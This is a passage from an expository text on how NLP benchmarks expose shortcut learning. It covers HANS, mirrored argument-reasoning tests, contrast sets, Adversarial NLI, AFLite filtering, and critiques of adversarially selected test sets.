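These counts also show why standard accuracy cannot reveal whether a model uses the overlap rule. A model that applied the rule wherever it fits and reasoned perfectly about all other pairs would get 261 of the 392,702 training examples wrong, or 0.07%. At that rate, it would get about seven wrong on a test set of 10,000.

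One of the rules applies to every pair in HANS. McCoy and colleagues wrote ten templates for each rule, five that support it and five that contradict it. One template that contradicts the subsequence rule pairs "The [noun 1] by the [noun 2] [verb]" with "The [noun 2] [verb]", as in "The lawyer by the actor ran" and "The actor ran". A program filled each of the 30 templates with 1,000 different sets of words, for a total of 30,000 examples.

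Generating the sentences let McCoy and colleagues rule out some other explanations for a right or wrong answer. They chose nouns and verbs that are plausible in any combination, because a model could otherwise reject "The book read the student" as absurd without looking at the premise. They also avoided unfamiliar grammar by using only verbs that appear in MNLI's training set at least 50 times in each construction the example depends on. Otherwise, a model that had only seen "believed" followed by a noun might not know that "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer".

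HANS has two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. For example, if "the actor was helped by the judge", the actor may also have helped the judge, but the sentence suggests otherwise. For models with three labels, McCoy and colleagues counted both "neutral" and "contradiction" as "non-entailment".

### Why the results must be split by label

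McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM processes the words in sequence, and SPINN combines them according to a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The fourth model was BERT, which they fine-tuned. The table gives accuracy in percent. Its last column averages the six HANS columns, each of which covers the same number of examples.

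| Model | MNLI | Entailed: overlap | Entailed: subsequence | Entailed: constituent | Not entailed: overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | All of HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 | 100 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 | 96 | 93 | 2 | 6 | 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 | 99 | 98 | 16 | 4 | 16 | 55 |

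The overall scores are close to 50%, which is also what random guessing would give. But the models were not guessing. Half of the HANS pairs are entailed, so overall accuracy is

½ × (accuracy on entailed pairs) + ½ × (accuracy on non-entailed pairs).

Because half the pairs are entailed, a model that guesses randomly and a model that always answers "entailment" both score 50% overall. Scoring the entailed and non-entailed pairs separately distinguishes the two, and it shows that the models almost always answered "entailment". On most of the non-entailed pairs they did far worse than chance, as they would if they were following the shortcut rules.

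The separate scores matter at higher levels of accuracy too. Reif and Schwartz fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a stronger model, on MNLI, and it scored 78.2% on HANS, slightly above the 76% average of the crowdworkers whom McCoy and colleagues tested. But the model scored 99.8% on entailed pairs and 56.5% on the others, so almost all of its errors were still in the direction that the rules predict. The crowdworkers scored 75% and 77%, so their errors did not follow this pattern.

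The human scores also help show whether HANS is a fair test, since premise (2) requires that the intended reasoning still lead to the right answer. Three linguists unfamiliar with the project scored 97%, so people who read the sentences carefully can nearly always find the intended label. The 76% is harder to interpret. It is the score of the 95 crowdworkers who remained after McCoy and colleagues excluded another 105 for missing at least one of ten easy control questions. Crowdworkers had scored 92% on MNLI in earlier work, so HANS is harder for ordinary readers as well.

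Some sentences in HANS resemble ones that psychologists use because people misread them. After reading "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic", some people say that Jerry played the violin. They treat "Jerry played the violin" as a unit because its words are adjacent, much as the subsequence rule does. McCoy and colleagues nevertheless doubt that the three rules explain the crowdworkers' errors, because the errors were about equally common under both labels.

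BERT's error rate also varied among the examples for each rule. It correctly rejected 39% of pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" and "The presidents saw the tourists", but none of the pairs that swapped subject and object. It also rejected about half of the pairs like "Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor" and "The senators ran", where the first sentence leaves open whether the second is true. When the hypothesis repeated the other clause of such a sentence, BERT always answered "entailment". A model that always applied the overlap rule would have scored zero on all of these pairs, so BERT must have made some exceptions.

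### One hundred copies of the same model

These results came from a single fine-tuned copy of BERT. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI to see whether they would behave alike. The copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the order of the training examples and in the random starting weights of the small classifier that turns BERT's output into a label.

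On MNLI's matched validation set, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. On HANS, their scores were also fairly similar for the entailed pairs and for most of the non-entailed ones. But on the non-entailed pairs that test the overlap rule, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks this group down by sentence type.

| Type | Example of a non-entailed pair | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
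|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. → The doctors saw the manager. | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. → The banker called the tourists. | 9% | 33% | 67% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 12% | 45% | 72% |
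| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% | 1% | 4% |

When the subject and object were swapped, which changes the meaning, one copy never gave the right answer, while another did in 66.2% of cases. Every copy still scored at least 93% on the entailed pairs with overlapping words, so the better copies were not just answering "non-entailment" more often overall.

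McCoy and colleagues suggest that training can end in many solutions that fit MNLI about equally well, and that which one a copy reaches depends on chance. This supports premise (1) more directly than a single failure does. If two copies score within about a percentage point of each other on MNLI but 66 points apart on swaps, then a copy's MNLI score is a very poor guide to how it handles swaps.

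It also limits what a HANS score can show about a type of model. The copy in the first experiment got 0% of the swaps right, but the average over 100 copies was 19%. Someone comparing one copy each of two models could easily mistake a difference due to luck for one due to design. The passives are an exception, since no copy got more than 4% of them right. Even the best results in the other rows are only moderately above the 50% that guessing would give.

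### Mirrored arguments

HANS targets rules that its makers specified in advance. Balancing the test set can also defeat a shortcut, by making a whole class of cues useless, including cues nobody has identified. Niven and Kao (2019) did this for the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*.

Each item in this task consists of a claim, a reason for it and two possible warrants. A warrant is the usually unstated assumption that connects the reason to the claim. The model has to pick the warrant that supports the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use Google. This is a good argument if other search engines do not redirect to Google. If all of them do, people have no real choice, and the opposite claim follows.

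Niven and Kao fine-tuned BERT on the task 20 times, and its best run scored 77%, compared with an average of 80% for people without training in the task. BERT's score surprised Niven and Kao because the items leave out much of the knowledge they require, such as what consumer choice has to do with monopoly.

Rodrigues, Branco and colleagues (2020), in *Reproduction and Revival of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task*, describe how cues got into the dataset. Annotators first wrote a warrant that would make the reason support the opposite claim, then changed it as little as possible to get a warrant for the original claim. The two warrants in an item therefore often differ by little more than a "not".

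Niven and Kao measured how useful such a cue is by its coverage and its productivity. Coverage is ξ = α/*n*, where *n* is the number of items and α is the number in which the cue appears in exactly one of the two warrants. Productivity, π, is the share of those α items in which the warrant containing the cue is correct. With two warrants, a cue is useful if its productivity is above one half.

For "not", the coverage is 0.64 and the productivity 0.61 over the whole dataset. A rule that picks the warrant with "not" where it can, and guesses otherwise, has an expected accuracy of

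ξπ + (1 − ξ)/2 = 0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36/2 ≈ 57%.

In the test set alone, the coverage is 0.77 but the productivity is only 0.52, so the same rule would score about 51.5%. "Not" by itself therefore explains almost none of the margin by which BERT's 77% exceeds chance. If BERT relied on cues, it must have combined many of them. Niven and Kao found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are", and in phrases such as "will not".

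They then trained BERT on partial inputs. With only the two warrants, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two. Niven and Kao added these gains to 71%, got 77%, and concluded that cues account for all of BERT's performance. The sum is less convincing because it uses only the best of the 20 runs in each condition. Adding the reason lowered the median score from 67.5% to 57.4%, and adding the claim instead lowered it to 50.3%. Like hypothesis-only baselines, these experiments also can't show what a model does with the full input.

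The mirrored test set provides better evidence. For every item, Niven and Kao added a copy with the claim negated and the other warrant marked as correct:

| | Original item | Mirrored copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Google isn't a harmful monopoly | Google is a harmful monopoly |
| Reason | Nobody has to use Google | (unchanged) |
| Correct warrant | Other engines don't redirect users to Google | All other engines redirect users to Google |
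| Incorrect warrant | All other engines redirect users to Google | Other engines don't redirect users to Google |

This works because the annotators had written each incorrect warrant to support the opposite claim. An item and its copy contain the same two warrants, so any rule that looks only at the warrants chooses the same one both times. That warrant is correct in one case and incorrect in the other, so the rule scores exactly 50% on the whole set, no matter how many cues it combines. The item and its copy also share the same reason, so adding the reason to the rule's input cannot raise its score.

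Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items and tested it on the mirrored set. It averaged 50%, and its best run scored 53%.

In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Benjamin Heinzerling compared the finding to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to perform intellectual tasks but was responding to its handler's unintentional cues. He also objected to Niven and Kao's name for the mirrored set, "adversarial dataset", because adversarial examples mislead a model into a wrong answer, whereas the mirrored set only makes the cues uninformative.

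The mirrored set is closer to HANS than its construction suggests. In each pair of items, a cue points to the right warrant in one item and the wrong warrant in the other, so half of the items are anti-biased. As with HANS, a model that follows the cue and a model that guesses both score 50%. Counting a pair as correct only if both answers are right would distinguish the two models. A rule based on the warrants alone would get none of the pairs right, random guessing would get 25%, and a competent reader would get most of them.

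### Later scores on the mirrored test

The task had been part of a public competition in 2018, and Rodrigues and colleagues reran six of the competing systems on the mirrored data. The winner fell from 71.4% to 50.0%. Four others scored between 46.6% and 52.3%. Only NLITrans was clearly above chance, at 55.5%, down from 62.3%. None of these systems used BERT, so the cues had helped several kinds of model.

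A model can also attempt the task without any training on it. In *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2019) joined the reason, the warrant and the claim into one text for each of the two warrants, and took as the answer the text to whose words the model assigned the higher average probability. RoBERTa-large scored 54.3% on the original items and 59.9% on the mirrored ones. Mirroring did not lower its score because it had never learned which warrants the annotators tended to mark as correct, but both scores were low for a task on which guessing would score 50%.

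Fine-tuned models later did much better. In *Shortcutted Commonsense*, Branco et al. (2021) fine-tuned five models on the mirrored version of the dataset. RoBERTa-large averaged 81.5% and T5-large 74.3%, while GPT-2 medium stayed near chance at 54.0%. For comparison, they cite a human score of 90.9%, but the people tested were trained in the task and worked on the original dataset, so the score does not show how well people do on the negated claims.

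The rise from BERT's 53% to RoBERTa-large's 81.5% has at least two possible causes. RoBERTa-large is a stronger model, and it was also trained on different data. Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original items, where cues in the warrants were useful, and then tested it on items where they were not. Branco and colleagues trained their models on data where relying on those cues did not help.

Branco and colleagues also tested RoBERTa-large on partial inputs. With only the reason and the warrants, it scored 50.0%, as the argument above requires. With only the claim and the warrants, it scored 78.5%. Adding the reason raised the score only to 83.1%, even though the model is supposed to connect the reason to the claim.

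Mirroring does not remove cues that depend on the claim and the warrant together. A model could follow the rule "pick the warrant with 'not' if the claim contains 'not', and otherwise pick the one without it". In the Google example, this rule picks the correct warrant for both the original and the copy. For other arguments it would be wrong both times, but if it is right more often than wrong, it still scores above chance after mirroring. Niven and Kao had noticed that training on mirrored data raised scores above chance, and they attributed this to cues of this kind.

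But the 78.5% does not prove that the model used a shortcut. A reader who knows only the claim, that Google is a harmful monopoly, can guess that the fitting assumption is that all other search engines redirect to Google. Knowing which statements support which claims is part of understanding an argument. Branco and colleagues suspected shortcuts, but they searched the mirrored data for individual words and phrases that could explain the scores and found no strong ones. They also found no overlap between the test items and the text they searched for signs of contamination, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation. The result shows that a model can do well on this test without using the reason, but it doesn't show how.

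### Contrast sets

The mirrored copies apply one fixed edit to every item. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) proposed a more flexible version, in which experts choose the edits by hand. They take an example from an existing test set and change it slightly, usually so that the correct answer changes too. For instance, if a passage says that an astronaut's career followed a normal course "once" NASA had picked her, the selection came first. Changing "once" to "before" reverses the order. Comparing a model's answers on the original and edited versions shows whether its answer changes when it should.

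Small edits leave most of an example's accidental patterns in place. A model that relies on one of them will tend to give the same answer before and after the edit, and so get one of the two wrong. Building HANS required guessing the model's rules first, but the experts who make these edits only need to know what the dataset is supposed to test. DROP, for example, is a reading test that requires arithmetic and counting, but 2 is the most common answer to its "How many" questions, and questions about the order of events often follow the order of the paragraph. The experts who edited DROP responded in part by adding more reasoning steps to the questions.

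Gardner and colleagues score a model by its contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it answers every example correctly. This is stricter than accuracy. If a model had an independent 0.8 chance of getting each example right, it would be consistent on only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of four-example sets. Gardner and colleagues built contrast sets for ten datasets, and one person could often produce 1,000 examples in about a week. Models were also less accurate on the edited examples than on the originals, in some cases by up to 25%.

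The experts made their edits without checking whether a model would fail on them, so that the results would not reflect one model's peculiarities, but this makes the quality of the test depend on their judgement. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that contrast sets can show that a model uses a wrong rule but not that it uses the right one, because nobody can write every relevant variation of an example.

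### Finding anti-biased examples automatically

Reif and Schwartz split an existing dataset into biased and anti-biased examples instead of writing new ones. They train a model on only the biased part of the training set and test it on only the anti-biased part of the test set. They amplify the bias deliberately, because in their view every large dataset retains some biases, and removing the obvious ones only makes it harder to see how models handle the rest. A model that does well after training on amplified biases is more likely to cope with subtle ones.

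They compare three ways of identifying the anti-biased examples, each of which uses RoBERTa-base, a smaller version of RoBERTa:

1. Dataset cartography fine-tunes the model on the full task and records how much probability it gives to the correct label after each pass through the training data. The examples with the lowest average probability count as anti-biased.
2. The partial-input method does the same with a partial-input baseline, such as a hypothesis-only model.
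3. The minority-example method groups examples by the similarity of their internal representations, the lists of numbers that a fine-tuned model computes for them. If most examples in a group are entailments, the group's neutral examples and contradictions count as anti-biased. Each test example joins the group of the training example most similar to it.

The table shows the results for RoBERTa-large on MNLI and on QQP, a set of question pairs in which the model must recognise duplicates. For both, the ordinary test is the validation set, because the test labels are not public. The biased portion contains about 80% of the training examples, and a random sample of the same size serves as a control.

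| Dataset | Training examples | Ordinary test | Anti-biased: cartography | Anti-biased: partial input | Anti-biased: minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | all | 90.4% | 59.9% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| MNLI | random sample | 90.3% | 59.5% | 79.7% | 71.9% |
| MNLI | biased only | 88.4% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 50.5% |
| QQP | all | 92.0% | 59.4% | 78.6% | 73.5% |
| QQP | random sample | 91.6% | 57.8% | 78.0% | 71.8% |
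| QQP | biased only | 88.3% | 49.0% | 60.3% | 31.3% |

The low scores in the "all" rows do not alone show that the model relied on bias, because some of the anti-biased examples may be mislabeled. The same is true of the hard examples of Gururangan and colleagues. The linguists' 97% score rules out mislabeling for most of HANS, but the automatic selection used here does not rule it out.

Comparing the rows for one dataset avoids this problem, because the test examples and their labels stay the same. Removing the anti-biased training examples from MNLI lowered accuracy by only two points on the ordinary test, but from 71.9% to 50.5% on the minority examples. Removing the same number of training examples at random had no effect on minority-example accuracy. Across four datasets, including two whose makers had tried to limit bias, the average drop on the anti-biased tests was 8.4 points with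 cartography, 16.2 with partial inputs and 32.5 with minority examples.

The 31.3% accuracy on QQP is especially informative because the task has only two labels. Random guessing would give about 50%, and every wrong answer on a minority example is the majority label of its group. The model therefore gave the majority label to about 69% of the minority examples, which suggests that it had learned to rely on the same similarities that defined the groups.

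Such a test may be unfair, because once the minority examples are gone, all the MNLI training examples in a group have the same label, and a rule that predicts the label from the group alone fits the training data perfectly. Nothing in the data favours the intended rule, as with the stars and moons that differed in both shape and position. Reif and Schwartz reply that the biased examples still contain information that a better learning method could use, but they acknowledge that real training sets would usually include some counterexamples.

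Putting 20% of the anti-biased examples back into the training set recovered about half of the accuracy the model had lost on the minority examples. Adding more helped much less, and even with 70% restored, the model was less accurate than after training on the full set. Two existing debiasing methods, applied to the biased training set instead, gained less than two points.

The automatic method covers biases that nobody has named. The difficult pairs in HANS all have the label "non-entailment", while MNLI's minority examples are difficult under all three labels. But a low score on the minority examples does not identify the shortcut responsible, whereas a low score on one part of HANS does.

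Reif and Schwartz also used HANS to test models trained on the biased part of MNLI, which they had selected with the minority-example method. Accuracy on the non-entailed pairs fell from 56.5% to 2.9%, while accuracy on the entailed pairs stayed at 99.8%. The method had not been set up to look for word overlap, yet removing the examples it selected made RoBERTa-large answer "entailment" almost every time, much as the weaker models had done in 2019.

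## Adversarial test sets: examples chosen because a model fails them

Reif and Schwartz found anti-biased examples without naming a shortcut, but they still had to define what makes an example biased. Researchers can avoid defining bias by keeping only the examples that a particular model gets wrong. These examples form an adversarial test set, and the model is called the adversary.

McCoy and colleagues chose the difficult sentences in HANS because three rules mislabel them, so BERT could have passed by not following those rules. A model used to select an adversarial test set has no such chance, because the set contains only examples it has already failed. Its errors can also have any cause, including a shortcut, a gap in its knowledge, a random error or a wrong label.

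### Adversarial NLI, round by round

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) paid crowdworkers to write hypotheses that would fool a model. Each worker received a short passage as the premise and a target label. After each attempt, the worker saw the probability the model assigned to each label. If the model predicted the target label, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds.

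Other workers then checked the examples that had fooled the model. They accepted an example if two of them agreed with the writer's label, and a third worker decided if the first two disagreed. In one accepted example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name follows from the passage, but the model classified it as "neutral".

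Nie and colleagues repeated the process three times. After each round they trained a stronger model, partly on the new examples, and workers in the next round tried to fool that model. FEVER, in the table, is a fact-checking dataset converted to the NLI format. The verified error rate is the share of all written examples that both fooled the model and passed the check.

| Round | Adversary | Adversary's training data | Premises | Verified error rate | Mean number of tries |
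|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | SNLI, MNLI | Wikipedia | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | Wikipedia | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | RoBERTa | the same, plus round 2 | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 8.6% | 6.4 |

In rounds 2 and 3, workers faced one of several copies of the model, picked at random each turn, so that they could not exploit the quirks of a single copy. The error rate rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of premises, but on Wikipedia premises alone it fell to 6.9%.

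Before other workers checked the examples, the model's error rates were 29.7%, 16.6% and 17.5%. In the last two rounds, these workers confirmed only about half of the model's apparent errors, so without the check, many of the test examples might have had wrong or doubtful labels.

The training set contains 162,865 examples, including ones the models got right. The test sets contain only verified examples that the models got wrong, with 1,000 in each of the first two rounds and 1,200 in the third. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score about 33% on each round.

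| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | MNLI, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (round 1 adversary) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 | 86.7 |
| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa (round 2 adversary) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 90.9 |
| RoBERTa (round 3 adversary) | the same, plus round 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 | 91.0 |
| RoBERTa | the same, plus round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 | 91.0 |

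BERT scores 0% on round 1 because Nie and colleagues built the test from examples it got wrong. The RoBERTa adversaries score above zero on their own rounds because the workers attacked several copies, and an example that fools one copy need not fool another. But their scores are well below chance, which suggests that the workers mostly found weaknesses that the copies shared.

An adversarial test set can have dataset bias of its own, because workers who write examples to fool a model still have writing habits. When Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on all the data but showed it only the hypotheses, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8% on the three rounds. Adding the premise improved accuracy by less than three points in rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues see this as a sign of how difficult the examples are, and they suggest that contradictions may still contain more negation than other hypotheses.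 A model might therefore score 45% on an adversarial test set without doing any inference.

### Filtering an existing dataset with AFLite

Collecting examples this way is slow, at almost five minutes per verified example. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, instead studied an algorithm, AFLite, that removes the easy examples from an existing dataset. They applied it to SNLI as follows:

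1. Fine-tune RoBERTa-large on a random tenth of the training set, then set that tenth aside. Use the fine-tuned model to compute an internal representation of every other example.
2. Pick 50,000 of these examples at random and train a linear classifier on them. Such a classifier can only multiply each number in the representation by a weight and add up the results. Use it to predict the labels of the examples it was not trained on. Do this 64 times with different random picks.
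3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the number of correct predictions for it divided by the total number of predictions for it.
4. Remove the 10,000 examples with the highest scores, but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on the remaining examples until fewer than 10,000 qualify for removal.

If 58 of the 64 classifiers were not trained on an example and 52 of those 58 labelled it correctly, the example's score is 52/58, or about 0.90, and the algorithm may remove it. Le Bras and colleagues also tried removing the most predictable examples in a single pass with a single model. RoBERTa then scored 72.1% on the remaining data, compared with 62.6% after the full procedure.

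"Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases" first tests AFLite on artificial data with a planted shortcut. The task was to tell apart points in concentric rings, which no straight line can separate. Extra numbers attached to 75% of the points gave away the answer. A linear classifier scored 83.5% before filtering and 50.7% after it, about the same as guessing. A more flexible classifier, which could learn the shape of the rings, fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. In this case, the filter removed most of the shortcut and kept the real task.

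On SNLI, the filter kept 92,000 of 550,000 training examples. Le Bras and colleagues trained and tested models on the filtered data, and also trained them on a random sample of the same size to see how much having less training data mattered.

| | Full SNLI | Random selection | Filtered SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
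| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The hypothesis-only score fell by 23.5 points, so the filter removed many examples that a model could solve using cues in the hypothesis, even though it had no information about which cues to look for.

For SNLI, unlike for the rings, the linear classifiers receive numbers from a fine-tuned RoBERTa, which may already have done part of the intended reasoning. An example can therefore be predictable because it contains a cue or because RoBERTa understood it. One of the removed examples has the premise "A man in a green apron smiles behind a food stand" and the hypothesis "A man smiles". Both the overlap rule and any competent reader get this right. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove examples that are genuinely easy.

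Another problem is that people disagreed more about the examples that remained. The human score, which measures how often the original annotators' individual labels matched the final label, fell to 77.8%. In one of these examples, the premise describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium, and the hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". The official label is "neutral", but many readers would choose "entailment".

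### Why an adversary's score says little about its ability

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman argues that absolute scores on adversarially collected test sets are meaningless as measures of what a model can do. If a model ever makes a mistake, anyone can build a test on which it scores zero.

Suppose that models A and B each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and that a test keeps only the 100 questions A missed. A scores 0%. The score of any other model depends on how many of A's errors it shares:

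score = 1 − (errors shared with A) / (errors made by A).

If B makes exactly the same errors as A, it also scores 0%. If its errors are independent of A's, it should miss about 10% of the 100 questions and score about 90%. The table adds a third model, C, which answers 950 of the original questions correctly and misses 50, all of which A also missed.

| Model | Score on all 1,000 questions | Errors shared with A | Score on the 100 questions |
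|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B, same errors as A | 90% | 100 | 0% |
| B, independent errors | 90% | about 10 | about 90% |
| C | 95% | 50 | 50% |

Model A's score of zero is not evidence about whether it understands the questions, because it would score zero on a test set made of its own 100 errors whether those errors came from a shortcut or from occasional lapses in sound reasoning.

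Selecting the questions that A fails also concentrates mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 reference answers are wrong, and that A answers all 20 of those questions correctly. Its answers are marked as errors, so the questions enter the test, where they make up 20% of the total instead of 2%. Someone who answered every question correctly would score 98% on the full set but only 80% on the test. Bowman gives a more extreme example. Annotators often disagree about NLI labels for good reasons, so one could build a test from only the examples on which a careful person differs from the majority, and that person would score 0%.

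Bowman worries that readers overlook how such a test was made. He cites Talmor and colleagues (2020), who used the Adversarial NLI results to claim that language models ignore negation. He accepts that AFLite doesn't automatically give a model a score of zero, since it relies on the errors of weak classifiers, but notes that it can still distort the score by any amount.

His objection applies to the score, but not to other information from the collection process. Each verified error is a real failure that researchers can study. Nie and colleagues labelled 500 such examples from each round by type, and found that more than 30% in the first two rounds involved numbers or quantities, such as working out an age from a date. The verified error rate is also informative, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that workers will find errors. If the workers and passages are comparable, a model that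 fails 7% of the time is harder to fool than one that fails 18% of the time. Bowman and Dahl suggest competitions that would compare how hard it is to collect valid adversarial examples against each of several systems.

### Whether the rankings are fair

Adversarial test sets can rank models in the wrong order. In the invented example, B with independent errors scores 40 points higher than C, even though C is the more accurate model. This is a problem for a defender who concedes that the scores mean little in isolation and uses them only to compare models, an option Bowman leaves open.

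Adversarial NLI shows a similar reversal. When both models are trained only on SNLI and MNLI, RoBERTa beats BERT by about four points on MNLI, but BERT leads by 3.5 and 6.7 points on rounds 2 and 3, where RoBERTa was the adversary. Bowman and Dahl warn that such tests reward models for differing from the adversary, even if they are no better. A developer could raise a new model's score by not pretraining it on the text used to pretrain the adversary, so that it makes different mistakes.

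Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, tested this with 18 models. They changed AFLite so that it filtered validation examples without training any classifiers on them. For SNLI, MNLI and two multiple-choice tests of common sense (Cosmos QA and SocialIQA), they used each model in turn as the adversary and tested all 18 on the examples that remained.

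Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly all models, which supports the claim that the method finds difficult examples. But the models' ranking changed with the adversary, and models did disproportionately badly when the adversary came from the same pretrained network as they did. In those cases no model rose in the ranking, and models typically dropped several places, except for the weakest, which had little or no room to fall.

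Some of this instability may be noise. Most of the models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI validation set. On the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of the newer DeBERTa network, none scored above 45%. Phang and colleagues note that when scores all fall between 35% and 45%, a few answers can change a model's rank. If 18 models are spread evenly over ten points, neighbours are about 0.6 points apart. On a test of 1,000 examples, a score near 40% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so chance alone could reorder many of the models. On the two common-sense tests, where most scores stayed far above chance, the stronger models still tended to rank higher.

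Phang and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries left SNLI and MNLI examples on which annotators had agreed less. Comparisons between models then depend on the most disputed labels. Using several adversaries together might make the test fairer to each of them, but it would not solve this problem, which appeared with every adversary.

They repeated the comparison on Adversarial NLI, with models trained on SNLI and MNLI. Most models scored near chance on rounds 2 and 3. The largest DeBERTa models did better, and RoBERTa-large, the adversary, scored clearly below chance. They drew no firm conclusion about data collected this way because they had so few adversaries to compare. They recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the adversary to measure how hard a test is.

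A ranking can therefore be informative only if the models are unrelated to the adversary, their scores are well above chance and people agree on the labels. Most of the models first tested on rounds 2 and 3 of Adversarial NLI did not meet the first two conditions.

### Whether training on adversarial data helps elsewhere

If an adversary's errors come from shortcuts, training on those errors should make a model more robust on other data. Early results were encouraging. Nie and colleagues replaced part of RoBERTa's SNLI and MNLI training data with Adversarial NLI, keeping the total size the same. This raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the round 1 validation set from 48.0% to 73.3% without lowering its accuracy on SNLI or MNLI. Le Bras and colleagues found that training on filtered SNLI raised RoBERTa's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in HANS, including a rise from 28.2% to 46.3% for the subsequence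 rule.

For *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups. All three wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages, and each answer had to be a phrase from the passage. One group earned a bonus for each question that fooled BERT, another earned a bonus for each that fooled ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model involved.

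They built three training sets from the same passages. The first contained the questions that had fooled the model. The second was a random sample of all the questions written by the same group, and the third was a random sample from the group that worked without a model. Each set had the same number of questions per passage, so differences in results could not come from the passages or the amount of data.

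Training on adversarial questions helped on other adversarial tests. On an earlier test set collected against RoBERTa, a RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT gave the exact answer 21.9% of the time, compared with 12.8% after training on ordinary questions. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six the advantage was more than ten points. One exception was DROP, the reading test with arithmetic, which was itself collected adversarially.

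The questions that had fooled the model were also worse training data than a random sample of the same workers' questions. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, BERT gave the exact answer 42.6% of the time after training on the questions that had fooled it, 51.9% after training on the random sample, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions.

A likely reason is that trying to fool a model changes what people ask. The workers who tried to fool BERT wrote more questions that required numerical reasoning and fewer that began with "who" or "when", perhaps because they noticed that BERT could answer these. Bowman and Dahl warn that adversarial selection can also remove test examples for skills that a task requires but that the model used to select the examples has already mastered. A high score on such a test would not show that a model has those skills.

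These findings do not rule out adversarial training in general. Phang and colleagues cite work by Wallace and colleagues (2021) in which many rounds of data collection produced better models. But the results of Kaushik and colleagues suggest that fixing one model's errors does not necessarily remove shortcuts, and may help only on tests built in a similar way.

### Model failures in recent benchmarks

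Benchmark designers still select questions that models fail. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected difficult questions from nearly 1,000 experts in many fields and sent a question to reviewers only if several leading models failed it. On multiple-choice questions, the models had to do worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this requirement, and expert reviewers helped reduce these to 2,500. The exam mainly tests academic knowledge and reasoning rather than reading, but it raises the same selection problem.

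Models available before the exam's release scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues say these low scores are partly by design. The scores are above zero because a model's answer to the same question can vary between attempts, so it can later get right some of the questions it failed during selection.

Selection can also push scores up. *FUSE* (2026) describes a method for choosing the best of several answers from a language model. It compares such methods on 649 questions from the exam, leaving out those for which none of the model's answers was correct, since no method could succeed on them. Single answers were right 52.1% of the time on this subset, a figure that is not comparable to a score on the whole exam.

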